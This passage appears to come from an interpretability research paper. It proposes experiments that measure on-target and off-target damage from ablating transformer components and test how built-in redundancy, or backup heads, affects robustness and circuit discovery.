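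$$H_{\text{on}}(S) = P_{\text{on}}(\emptyset) - P_{\text{on}}(S), \qquad H_{\text{off}}(S) = P_{\text{off}}(\emptyset) - P_{\text{off}}(S).$$

A comparison under equal damage should remove the same number of components and disturb the residual stream by the same amount, since removing a head that contributes a lot to the stream does more damage than removing one that contributes little. Repeating the comparison with weight noise, corrupted prompts and adversarial inputs would show which kinds of robustness change together.

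Experimenters could use the same models to measure how much redundancy reduces interpretability. An experimenter who knows which components perform each function can score single removals, restorations and joint removals by how many of those components they find and how many others they wrongly include. The drop in score from models with one copy to models with three would measure the reduction, which might be small for joint removals.

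Separate studies have done parts of this. Stevinson and colleagues varied overlap with known features but attacked only the inputs. Ennis and colleagues removed equally large subnetworks from different layouts without matching their parameters or accuracy. Salomone and colleagues recorded on-target and off-target damage in one finished model, and Kerce and Fox measured off-target damage in three designs of different sizes.

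The hardest part is getting networks whose backups are already known. Most of the transformers compiled from known programs contain no backups, and the published list of backups in GPT-2 small may contain errors. A direct test would need trained networks with backups that the experimenter deliberately created, perhaps by controlling which parts learn from which data, as Roland and colleagues did for removable modules.
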